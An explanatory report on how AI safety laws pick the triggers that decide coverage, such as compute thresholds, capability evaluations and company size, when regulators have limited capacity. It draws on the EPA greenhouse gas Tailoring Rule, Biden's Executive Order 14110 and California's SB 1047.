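# Choosing what AI safety rules key on when regulators have limited capacity

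## What a trigger is and why the regulator's capacity matters

AI safety regulation consists of laws, executive orders and agency rules that aim to reduce the harm artificial intelligence systems can do through deliberate misuse, malfunction or careless use in sensitive settings. Much of the recent lawmaking concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models are expensive to train, and other companies build them into their own products. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called frontier models. Hadfield (2026) reports in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that more than 1,000 AI bills had been introduced in US states by the middle of 2025.

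An AI safety law has to settle whom it covers. Most AI systems pose little danger, and imposing the same obligations on a spam filter and a frontier model would waste the effort of both companies and the regulator. So drafters pick a fact, called the trigger, such as the size of a model or how someone uses it, and the rule applies only to parties for whom that fact holds. A trigger is administrable to the extent that the regulator can tell whether a party has met it, using the staff, skills, information and legal powers it has. Many triggers that sound sensible are not administrable. A legislator may well worry about "a model that could help someone build a biological weapon", but a regulator with no biologists, no access to the model and no agreed test cannot apply that trigger.

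### Trigger and duty

The trigger is distinct from the duty, which is what a covered party must then do, such as publish a safety plan, report to the government or submit to an audit. US chemical safety law clearly separates the two. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, trace the law to the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in India killed more than 2,000 people. In 1990 Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to list toxic, flammable, reactive and explosive chemicals, and to write management practices for firms that use more than a specified level of them. That level is the trigger, and an inspector can check an inventory to see whether a firm exceeds it. A covered firm must then work out what could go wrong in each of its processes, write procedures for normal running and for emergencies, certify those procedures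 every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. This duty is far harder to judge, because it takes an engineer to tell a good hazard analysis from a poor one.

Debates about AI rules often mix up complaints about the duty, such as too much paperwork, with complaints about the trigger, such as covering the wrong companies. The two do interact, because a heavier duty gives companies more reason to avoid the trigger. A measure that works well as the trigger for a light reporting requirement may therefore stop working when a legislature uses it to decide who needs a license.

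Lawmakers have used or proposed five main kinds of trigger for AI, of which training compute needs the most explanation. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes data, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, whereas the similar abbreviation FLOPS, which chip makers use, measures speed in operations per second. A cluster of chips that performs 10^19 operations per second would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

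Business law commonly uses company size as a trigger, usually measured by revenue, assets or headcount. A rule can also key on a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Similarly, laboratories test whether American children's products meet the limit of 100 parts per million of lead. Another possible trigger is the deployment domain, the setting in which someone uses the system, such as hiring, credit or medicine. An incident can also be the trigger, in which case the duty begins only after something has gone wrong.

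Only some of these triggers measure danger directly. Training compute and revenue are proxies, quantities that officials can measure and use in place of something they can't. A proxy will cover some cases that pose little risk (over-inclusion) and miss some that pose much (under-inclusion). Companies can also game a proxy, which means changing the measured quantity to escape the rule without reducing the risk.

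### What legal theory has to offer

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule's content is set before people act, for example by covering any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A standard gets much of its content afterward, when an official or a court decides what "unreasonable risk" meant in a particular case. Rules typically take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, both for the people who must predict how an adjudicator will read them and for the adjudicator. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to their plans. An agency drafts a requirement once but has to interpret it in every case, so rules are attractive to a small office with many cases to decide.

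Kaplow separates this from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule may be one number or forty pages of tables. A published capability evaluation with a fixed pass mark is therefore as much a rule as a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only more complicated, although some people treat capability evaluations as the flexible alternative to a compute threshold. An instruction to developers to carry out "appropriate" testing, by contrast, is a standard.

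In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver named three qualities of a good rule. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined and generally accepted meaning among the people it addresses. It is accessible if they can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive effort, and congruent if it produces the behavior the policymaker wanted. These qualities conflict, which Diver illustrated with the retirement of airline pilots. The actual US rule barred anyone from flying a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. Diver compared it with two alternatives. One would bar any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident." The other would disqualify pilots using tables that combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

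The age-sixty rule is easy to understand, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the cockpit. The "unreasonable risk" version seems faithful to the rule's purpose, but different officials will interpret it in widely different ways. The tables are objective and may even sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age rule brings back the same problems. If robust sixty-year-olds may keep flying, somebody has to define "robust", and the options are a vague phrase ("reasonably healthy"), a clear test that measures the wrong thing (Diver's example is bench-pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes), or the tables again.

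Among AI triggers, a compute threshold is close to the age-60 rule, a ban on models that pose unreasonable risk corresponds to the second version, and a battery of capability evaluations corresponds to the tables. But a compute threshold is easier to avoid than an age limit, because a developer can change how much compute goes into a model or how it counts that compute. Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, compare this to banking. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people and businesses responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones.

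Diver also observed that agencies with crowded enforcement dockets tend to adopt the most transparent rules, because unclear rules generate disputes that the agency then has to resolve. Of four agencies he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had both the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for setting penalties. Four agencies are thin evidence, and the example concerns how penalties are set rather than whom a rule covers, but the mechanism is plausible. It probably applies more strongly to rules about AI in hiring or lending, which can reach thousands of firms, than to rules about frontier models, which reach few. For frontier models, the scarce resource is the expertise each decision requires. Diver also warns that arbitrary rules invite demands for exemption, and that handling the petitions can use up many of the resources a crude rule was supposed to save.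 He expects rational policymakers to accept a more flexible or intricate formula where a misclassification would do great harm, and missing a dangerous model could be such a case.

Coglianese and Lazer focus on the duty a rule imposes. Government can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. Rules about results work if the agency can measure them at reasonable cost, while rules that prescribe a technology work if firms are similar and their methods are stable. If neither condition holds, there is a strong case for what they call management-based regulation, which requires the firm to analyze its own hazards and write a plan to control them. Meat inspection moved in this direction in 1996 because inspectors who examined carcasses by sight and smell had difficulty detecting microbes.

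Frontier AI seems to be a clear example of the hard case, because the added risk from a given model is difficult to measure and training methods keep changing. This makes the trigger more important. An agency that cannot grade results and must rely on companies' plans needs at least a plain fact to determine which companies have to write one. A footnote in Coglianese and Lazer suggests how a proxy might work. An agency regulating carbon dioxide does not need a detector on every chimney, because it can calculate emissions from the inputs. Compute thresholds rest on a similar hope, that the amount of computation used in training can stand in for capability. However, no fixed relationship links FLOPs to capability the way chemistry links a ton of coal to the carbon dioxide it produces.

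### Criteria for a threshold

The fullest attempt to turn such considerations into advice for AI lawmakers is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that California's governor commissioned in 2024. The group defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest with a set value and subjects parties above that value to more scrutiny than those below. It concedes that any threshold is a compromise, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides them at one point, and because a threshold must use something measurable even where the risk is not.

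They first advise choosing a quantity that fits the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt firms by headcount or revenue. One that fears the misuse of particular capabilities should use evaluations of those capabilities, and one that fears wide disruption should consider how many people use a model and for what. They then name three practical criteria.

One way triggers differ is in determination time, which is when the quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but evaluation results come only after development, and a model's effect on society is known only after release. Some triggers therefore come too late for some duties. A government can hardly expect a company to have handled training data carefully if the company learns it is covered only once the model is on the market.

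The next criterion, measurability, includes whether people agree on how to measure the trigger. If they don't, implementation may stall while companies and officials argue about the method.

The remaining criterion is external verifiability, or whether outsiders can check if a trigger applies to a company. Bommasani and colleagues point to a New York law that left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance," in which hardly any companies did what the law required and outsiders could not easily tell whether the silent ones were breaking the law or not covered by it. Such self-classification recurs throughout AI regulation.

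The sources do not quite agree on how easy training compute is to verify. Toner and Fist call compute relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. Bommasani and colleagues think that outsiders may be able to reproduce evaluation results, whereas checking training compute may require some means of monitoring the hardware that developers use. A developer, or the operator of the data center it rents, can easily count operations, but an agency without access to either has to take the developer's word. For this and other reasons, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute works best as a first filter, a low-effort way to pick out companies that may deserve a closer look. They also urge lawmakers to provide for changing the metric itself, not just the threshold.

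### What the regulator must be able to do

Closer scrutiny requires someone able to carry it out. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the four most common proposals for US AI regulation are technically and institutionally feasible. A proposal is technically feasible if engineers have an agreed way to do what the law requires, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to develop the regulation and put it into effect.

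Even disclosure, under which companies publish information about their systems, requires an agency to have technical staff who know what to ask for and can verify the replies. Some of the desired information, such as a reliable forecast of a system's future effects, may be impossible to collect. Registration requires companies to file information with the government. The criteria for who must register may not track risk, and the government would have to handle the volume of filings, evasion and coordination between agencies. Licensing requires the government to define standards for models whose eventual uses nobody knows, and then supervise the license holders. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, estimates that setting up the necessary agency and criteria would take months, if not years. Auditing requires uniform, workable criteria and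 auditors who are independent of the companies they examine. Guha and colleagues wrote that no US agency was well placed or funded to carry out AI audits itself, and cited a figure of fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs entering public service in 2022. *Position* (2024), a paper on research and talent in AI governance, describes a shortage of technical tools as well as people.

Guha and colleagues write mostly about duties, but their argument also applies to triggers, arguably with more force. An agency that is weak at judging safety plans will still receive them, but if it cannot tell who had to write one, it may not notice when plans are missing.

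Regulatory capacity can change, though, and two recent proposals try to get around the shortage. Hadfield favors a national registry for the largest models, with a threshold based on where the government's knowledge ends rather than where danger begins. Developers would disclose information confidentially but would not have to meet a safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new hire may legally work, so thousands of customers would help enforce the rule. Registry staff would learn about the field from the filings. The scheme considerably reduces the demand on officials, but buyers would still need a technical way to verify a model's registration, possibly every time they use it.

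Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would instead give private auditors deep access to companies' confidential information, so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on government expertise. They also want a body to audit the auditors and the government to give final approval to that body's standards, so some of the burden would return to the state. They caution that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers change their systems. A trigger that depends on an expert's findings can go out of date just as quickly.

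### Five questions for any trigger

The theory and the practical criteria together suggest five questions to put to each law, order or proposal.

1. Who measures? It may be the company, the agency, or a third party such as an auditor, a data center operator or a customer.
2. When is the answer known? An answer that arrives before training leaves room for duties during training. One that arrives after an accident leaves room only for response and repair.
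3. What does it cost to check? The cost includes the agency's working time and also the kind of person it needs, since a clerk is easier to hire than a specialist in software exploits.
4. How can a company game it? The cheapest method of getting under the line matters most, along with whether that method reduces the risk or merely moves it out of sight.
5. Who can update it? An agency that may change a number by its own decision is in a different position from one that must wait for a legislature, and power over the number does not always bring power over the metric.

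An example with invented numbers shows how the answers interact. An office of 35 people must decide which of 200 candidate models should fall under a strict safety rule. Ten of the models are dangerous, but nobody knows which. A thorough capability test always gives the right answer and takes half a staff-year per model, such as three people working for two months. Looking up a proxy takes a hundredth of a staff-year per model, or about two working days. The proxy flags 30 models, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. Suppose, generously, that all 35 employees work only on this for a year.

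| Approach | Staff-years used | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 200 models | 100 (the office has 35) | 0 | 0 |
| Test as many as one year allows (70, chosen at random) | 35 | 6.5 on average | 0 |
| Proxy alone | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Proxy first, then test the 30 flagged models | 17 | 2 | 0 |

Testing every model is the best policy in theory, but it would take the office almost three years, and by then many of the results would describe models that no longer exist in that form. The office does worst if it tests what it can and stops at the end of the year. Using the proxy alone takes almost no staff time and misses two dangerous models, but it puts 22 harmless ones under a strict rule, and their developers will presumably complain, petition and sue. Using the proxy to choose which models to test keeps the harmless ones from falling under the strict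 rule, but takes 15 more staff-years. It still misses the two dangerous models, because the office never tests them.

The regulator has 18 staff-years left over, enough to test 36 of the 170 unflagged models at random. On average this would catch only 0.4 of the two dangerous models the proxy missed. It might still be worth doing, because finding a dangerous model among the unflagged ones would be a sign that the proxy has begun to fail.

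The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the test overlooks one dangerous model in ten, the combined approach misses 2.8 dangerous models on average, more than the proxy alone misses. If the developers of three flagged dangerous models get them under the threshold, the number missed rises from two to five under either approach, and better testing of the flagged models would not reduce it.

The proxy can also fail in the other direction, by flagging too many ordinary models. After the initial look-up, the office has 33 staff-years left, enough to test at most 66 flagged models. If ordinary models grow until 90 of the 200 cross the threshold, the combined approach would need 47 staff-years. If the office can raise the threshold, it could bring the number of flagged models down to what it can test, at the risk of letting more dangerous models through. If a statute sets the threshold, the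 office has to leave at least 24 flagged models untested each year until the legislature changes it.

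## Greenhouse gas permits: a threshold that required more permits than agencies could process

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem in 2010. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires permits for polluters that emit at least a set number of tons per year. When those thresholds were about to apply to carbon dioxide, EPA calculated that one permit program would grow from about 15,000 sites to about six million. This is probably the best-documented example of a regulatory threshold creating more work than the agencies enforcing it could handle. EPA published detailed estimates of the workload, and the Supreme Court later ruled on EPA's response.

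### What Congress thought it was counting

The Act has two permit programs for stationary sources such as factories, power plants and heating systems. Under Prevention of Significant Deterioration, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a large source, or modifies one in a way that significantly raises emissions. It must also install the "best available control technology," which officials determine case by case. Under Title V, a large source needs an operating permit, which lists all its obligations under the Act in one document and generally adds no new pollution limits. State and local agencies issue most permits of both kinds.

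A source needs a construction permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant," or 100 tons if it belongs to one of 28 listed categories. The threshold for operating permits is 100 tons. Both programs count potential emissions, meaning what the equipment would emit if it ran at full capacity all year. An engineer can calculate this amount before construction begins, so the trigger does well on determination time and measurability.

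Congress wrote the construction thresholds in 1977 with pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and soot in mind. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010), usually called the Tailoring Rule, describes a memorandum that Congress relied on at the time. The memorandum listed typical emissions for different kinds of plant, including a class of small boilers that each emitted about 2 tons a year. EPA staff concluded that "most truly small boilers and typical space heating operations would not be covered." Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, told the Senate that the bill excluded houses, dairies, hospitals, schools and grocery stores.

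That reasoning fails for carbon dioxide because it is a main product of burning fuel, whereas the older pollutants are mostly impurities and by-products. According to EPA, a natural gas boiler rated above 0.5 million British thermal units an hour emits at least 250 tons of carbon dioxide a year. At the same rate, the memorandum's typical small boiler, rated at 1.3 million, would emit about 650 tons, more than 300 times its output of the pollutants Congress had considered. Counting potential emissions brought in still more buildings. EPA assumed that a typical home uses its heating equipment at 10 percent of capacity and a typical commercial building at 15 percent, so potential emissions were ten times actual emissions for homes and nearly seven times for commercial buildings.

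The permit requirement for boilers in schools was an unintended result of earlier legal decisions. For decades EPA had read "any air pollutant" in the permit rules to mean any pollutant it regulated under any part of the Clean Air Act. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's general definition of an air pollutant. In 2009 EPA found that they endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to limit emissions from new cars. The car standards took effect on January 2, 2011. On EPA's reading, carbon dioxide became a regulated pollutant that day, and the old permit thresholds applied to it automatically.

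### Checking the estimates

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), repeated EPA's estimates of what would have followed.

| | Existing program | With greenhouse gases at the statutory thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications per year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Agencies' yearly cost, construction permits | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
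| Sources needing operating permits | fewer than 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Agencies' yearly cost, operating permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

These figures match the Tailoring Rule, but several are less certain than they appear. In some passages EPA puts the existing number of construction permits at 280, not 800. The lower figure leaves out sources in areas that failed at least one national air quality standard. EPA estimated that there were 520 such sources, had no data on how many also needed this type of permit, and assumed that all of them did. The projected increase is therefore about 100-fold from the Court's baseline of 800 and about 290-fold from 280.

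The 82,000 figure is double what EPA projected when it proposed the rule in October 2009. Comments from states and industry persuaded EPA to make several changes, including raising its assumption about the share of sources that undertake a major modification each year from 2 percent to 4 percent. The $21 billion a year for operating permits applies only to the first three years, when agencies would issue the initial permits. The Court also cited $147 billion in costs to the newly covered sources alongside annual figures, but that amount is a three-year total, or $49 billion a year.

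Nobody ever tested EPA's forecasts, and EPA had a motive to overstate the burden because it was arguing for permission to avoid it. But every permitting agency that commented on the question said it could not run the programs at the statutory thresholds. Even if EPA's forecasts were ten times too high, agencies would still have faced ten times as many construction permits and about 40 times as many operating permits as before.

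Agencies could not have hired enough staff in time. By EPA's figures, they would have needed about 10,000 more full-time staff for construction permits and 229,000 for operating permits. In a survey of 43 state and local agencies, respondents expected hiring to take two years even for a much smaller increase than EPA projected, and a quarter of the agencies were under a hiring freeze. Without new staff, they expected the average operating permit to take almost ten years instead of six months, although the Act allows 18 months. Steel mills and power plants would have waited in the same queue as dry cleaners, so covering too many small sources would have damaged the regulation of large ones.

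### A threshold set by workload

EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year, 400 or 1,000 times the figures in the statute. It measured emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by its warming effect, so a ton of methane counted as 21 tons. At first, from January 2011, the permit requirements for greenhouse gases applied only to "anyway" sources, those that needed a permit anyway because of other pollutants. From July 2011, a source could need a permit for its greenhouse gases alone if it passed the new threshold. EPA left open whether it would lower the threshold later, but ruled out going below 50,000 tons before April 2016.

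To choose the number, EPA estimated the agencies' workload at several candidate thresholds, including these:

| Greenhouse gas threshold (tons per year) | Large sources covered | Agencies' yearly cost, both programs | Share of stationary-source greenhouse emissions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyway" sources only | 15,000 | $78 million | 65% |
| 100,000 (75,000 for modifications) | 15,550 | $105 million | 67% |
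| 50,000 | 18,500 | $147 million | 70% |
| 25,000 | 22,500 | $355 million | 75% |
| 100 or 250, as in the statute | 6.1 million | $22.5 billion | 78% |

EPA first proposed a threshold of 25,000 tons. Lowering it to the statutory numbers would have multiplied the cost by more than 60 and covered another three percent of emissions. EPA instead raised the threshold to 100,000 tons after states replied that even 25,000 would overwhelm them. The final number therefore reflects how much work the agencies could do, much as the office in the invented example would raise its threshold to fit its staff. EPA acknowledged that it had not tried to identify the amount of greenhouse gas too small to matter, which might have been far lower.

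The statute set numerical thresholds, however, so EPA needed a legal reason to depart from them. One of its arguments was administrative necessity, a doctrine it drew mainly from *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a federal appeals court decision about the same construction permits. The doctrine rests on the presumption that Congress does not order agencies to do the impossible. As EPA described it, an agency must first simplify its procedures as far as the statute allows. If it still lacks the staff and funds for the task, it may phase in or adjust the requirement, but only as far as necessary to make it workable.

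EPA considered three simplifications: counting something closer to actual emissions, issuing one general permit for many similar sources, and specifying standard control technology for each type of source. It expected meaningful versions of these to take more than two years to develop, but the deadline was months away. It also argued that a literal reading of the statute would produce absurd results that Congress couldn't have wanted, and that agencies may carry out a large mandate one step at a time.

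EPA had a legal argument for raising the thresholds, but a new federal figure had no effect in the many states that had copied the 100- and 250-ton thresholds into their own laws. Some of those states expected to need as long as two years to amend them. EPA therefore put the change into a definition that states could adopt by reinterpreting their existing rules. It later withdrew its approval of 24 states' programs as they applied to greenhouse gas sources below the new thresholds.

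### What the Supreme Court allowed

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new threshold by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted EPA's account of the workload. He concluded that "any air pollutant" in the permit triggers could not sensibly include greenhouse gases, because counting them would make the permit programs unworkable. In his view, EPA had chosen the wrong reading, and although an agency short of resources "may change its own conduct," it could not replace the numbers Congress had set.

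EPA also could not simply have left small sources alone, because the Act lets private citizens sue violators. Penalties at the time ran up to $37,500 a day, so a school with a large boiler would have remained at risk even if EPA had promised not to act against it. EPA lost even though the *Chevron* doctrine then required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so agencies now have even less room to interpret statutes.

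Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part in the U.S. Supreme Court case *UARG v. EPA*, agreed that nobody could apply the 250-ton figure literally to carbon dioxide. But he would have read the unwritten exception into "any source" rather than "air pollutant", leaving EPA free to exempt small emitters. This reading fits the threshold's purpose better, since Congress wanted to spare small businesses, not to let a large plant emit unlimited carbon dioxide without a permit because its other emissions were low. The majority replied that "air pollutant", unlike a number, needs interpretation. Breyer's approach would have let an agency enforce a figure hundreds of times higher than the one Congress enacted.

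EPA won the other half of the ruling, seven votes to two. "Anyway" sources could still have to install the best available control technology for greenhouse gases, because this added moderately to the duties of companies already in the program and brought in no new ones. The government's lawyer told the Court that these sources produced about 83 percent of greenhouse emissions from stationary sources, while the additional sources EPA had wanted to cover produced about 3 percent. EPA's 2010 table put the first figure at only 65 percent, and the Court's opinion leaves the difference unexplained, but by either figure EPA kept most of what it wanted. Leiter (2015), in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, recounts that Scalia described the decision from the bench as essentially a win for the agency. EPA estimated that using the existing list of permit holders as the trigger cost agencies only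 about $4 million a year more than the programs already did.

A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion also recognizes that EPA may set two minimum levels that the Act does not specify. One is how much a modification must add to emissions before it needs a permit, and the other is how much of a pollutant a large source must emit before the technology requirement applies. EPA still had to justify these levels as amounts too small to matter, which it had not done for its 75,000-ton figure.

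The chain of definitions that made greenhouse gases subject to construction permits may also end that requirement. In February 2026 EPA rescinded the 2009 endangerment finding and the vehicle standards built on it (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). Environmental and public health groups sued on the day the rule was published (DLA Piper, 2026). The rescission did not itself repeal greenhouse gas limits for stationary sources (Foley & Lardner, *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*). But if the rescission survives in court, greenhouse gases may no longer count as a regulated pollutant for construction permits (Trinity Consultants, *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding Is Final*).

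### How far the case applies to AI

A legal threshold depends on assumptions about what it counts. A threshold of 250 tons singled out large industrial plants only while it counted pollutants that small boilers barely emit. Congress did not write that assumption into the threshold, and a decision about cars was enough to make it false. A compute threshold similarly depends on assumptions about how developers train models and which operations count. A legislature that copies 10^26 FLOP into a new law, or an agency that redefines "training," ought to check again who exceeds the threshold.

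The case also shows that an agency cannot correct a number fixed in a statute unless the legislature has given it that power. EPA had the data, a public comment process and near-universal agreement that the old figures made no sense for carbon dioxide, but it could not substitute its own. Congress could have changed the figures itself or delegated the power in advance. The EU delegated this kind of power when it let the European Commission amend the compute threshold in its AI Act, and some 2026 federal bills would do so through rulemaking.

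The analogy to AI is weak on volume because millions of buildings burn fuel, while few companies train frontier models. EPA estimated that an industrial construction permit takes 301 hours of officials' time. At that rate, permits for 20 AI developers would occupy about three employees for a year. Regulators are more likely to run short of expertise than of staff hours, and a better-placed threshold would not fix that.

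Regulators could still have too many cases to handle if an AI rule reached beyond the original developers. About three quarters of the construction permits that EPA projected were for modifications to existing sources. Many companies likewise modify existing AI models by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the company's own data. If a rule treated every fine-tuned version as a new model needing its own review, regulators could face thousands of cases, even if only a few developers built the original models.

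## The first 10^26 rules in the United States: Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047

One section of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government about AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). The order let the Commerce Department rewrite its thresholds for AI, whereas EPA could not change the numbers that Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act. California's legislature used the same figure of 10^26 the next year in SB 1047, a much stricter bill. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Many of the arguments for and against using compute as a trigger began in the dispute over these two measures.

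### What companies had to report

The order targeted "dual-use foundation models," which it defined mainly by what they can do. Such a model performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Officials could not apply this definition without testing the model. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for who had to report, and set temporary ones for the meantime.

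Under the temporary conditions, a developer had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. The order counted both integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) and floating-point operations, so the developer's choice of number format didn't affect the count.

The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. It covered a cluster if its machines sat in one data center, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of full speed. Officials could use these reports to check on developers, by questioning any company that owned such a cluster but reported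 no training.

The order required little of developers. They had to describe their training plans, say who held the finished model's parameters and how they protected them, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that the order did not require companies to run such tests or adopt any security measure, although having to report on them put pressure on companies to do so.

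Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security gathered the first reports in January 2024 through a mandatory survey of companies it had already identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. These confirmations would have helped with the "null compliance" seen in New York by letting the bureau distinguish a company that had dropped below the threshold from one that had stopped filing.

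The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The zero is odd because the bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but according to the notice, the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use." Companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. A small office could have kept track of 15 companies, far fewer than EPA's six million sources, though it would still have needed specialists to judge what they reported about biological weapons or software exploits.

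The proposal also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, two companies could have reported totals that differed by a factor of two for identical training runs. It defined training to include fine-tuning. For clusters, it raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data center.

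The bureau left biological models to a separate survey. The order's 10^23 threshold for these models was the weakest part of its trigger. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense, because researchers had published little on how the abilities of biological models grow with compute, and data quality seems to matter more for them than for general-purpose models. Specialized biological tools also need roughly a hundredth as much compute, so many more developers can afford to train them.

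President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, four months after Commerce proposed the rule. Caputo (2025) wrote that month in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many rules the order had called for would remain in place until the agencies rescinded them. The order had given Commerce wide flexibility by letting it choose both the metric and the thresholds. But a president can revoke an executive order in a day, whereas the Clean Air Act's unworkable thresholds survived because only Congress could change them.

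### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in late August 2024. It covered a model if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer would calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

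The lower tier was high enough to exclude nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as the original training, and the largest share they knew of for a large model was about 14 percent. One percent of 10^26 is 10^24, a thirtieth of the lower tier. The bill made the original developer responsible for copies modified with less compute than that tier, which it called derivatives. But its definition of a derivative was confusing. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that most companies make.

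SB 1047 imposed far heavier duties than the order. It required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, it also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The state attorney general could sue, and for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. In Kaplow's terms, the bill used a rule to decide who was covered and a standard to decide what they had to do.

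Developers would have decided for themselves whether the bill covered them, but the attorney general could also have learned about them from others. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. It would also have protected employees who reported violations.

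The $100 million condition was probably more important than it looked. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million if a developer rented leading Nvidia chips for $1.80 an hour each. Applying their figure to the other thresholds gives the following costs.

| Threshold | Operations | Estimated cost of computing | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, biological models | 10^23 | $70,000 | none |
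| SB 1047, fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 | $21 million | over $10 million |
| Executive order, other models | 10^26 | $70 million | none |
| SB 1047, newly trained models | 10^26 | $70 million | over $100 million |

At that price, a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations would have cost too little for SB 1047 to cover it, and a developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26. But Heim and Koessler call their rental price optimistic, and at $2.60 an hour the same 10^26 operations would cost just over $100 million. Whether the bill covered a developer near the line could therefore have depended on which market price the developer used. The table also shows how low the order's biological threshold was, since many university laboratories can spend $70,000.

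The cost condition would also have raised the bill's effective threshold over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years for AI chips. If so, the $100 million that bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026. As computing got cheaper, this would have kept smaller companies exempt but also exempted larger and larger models.

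From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two compute figures every year, with each change subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, academics, and people from the AI industry and the open-source community. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. It therefore could not have brought a $20 million model that turned out to be dangerous under the law by lowering the compute threshold.

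### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them.

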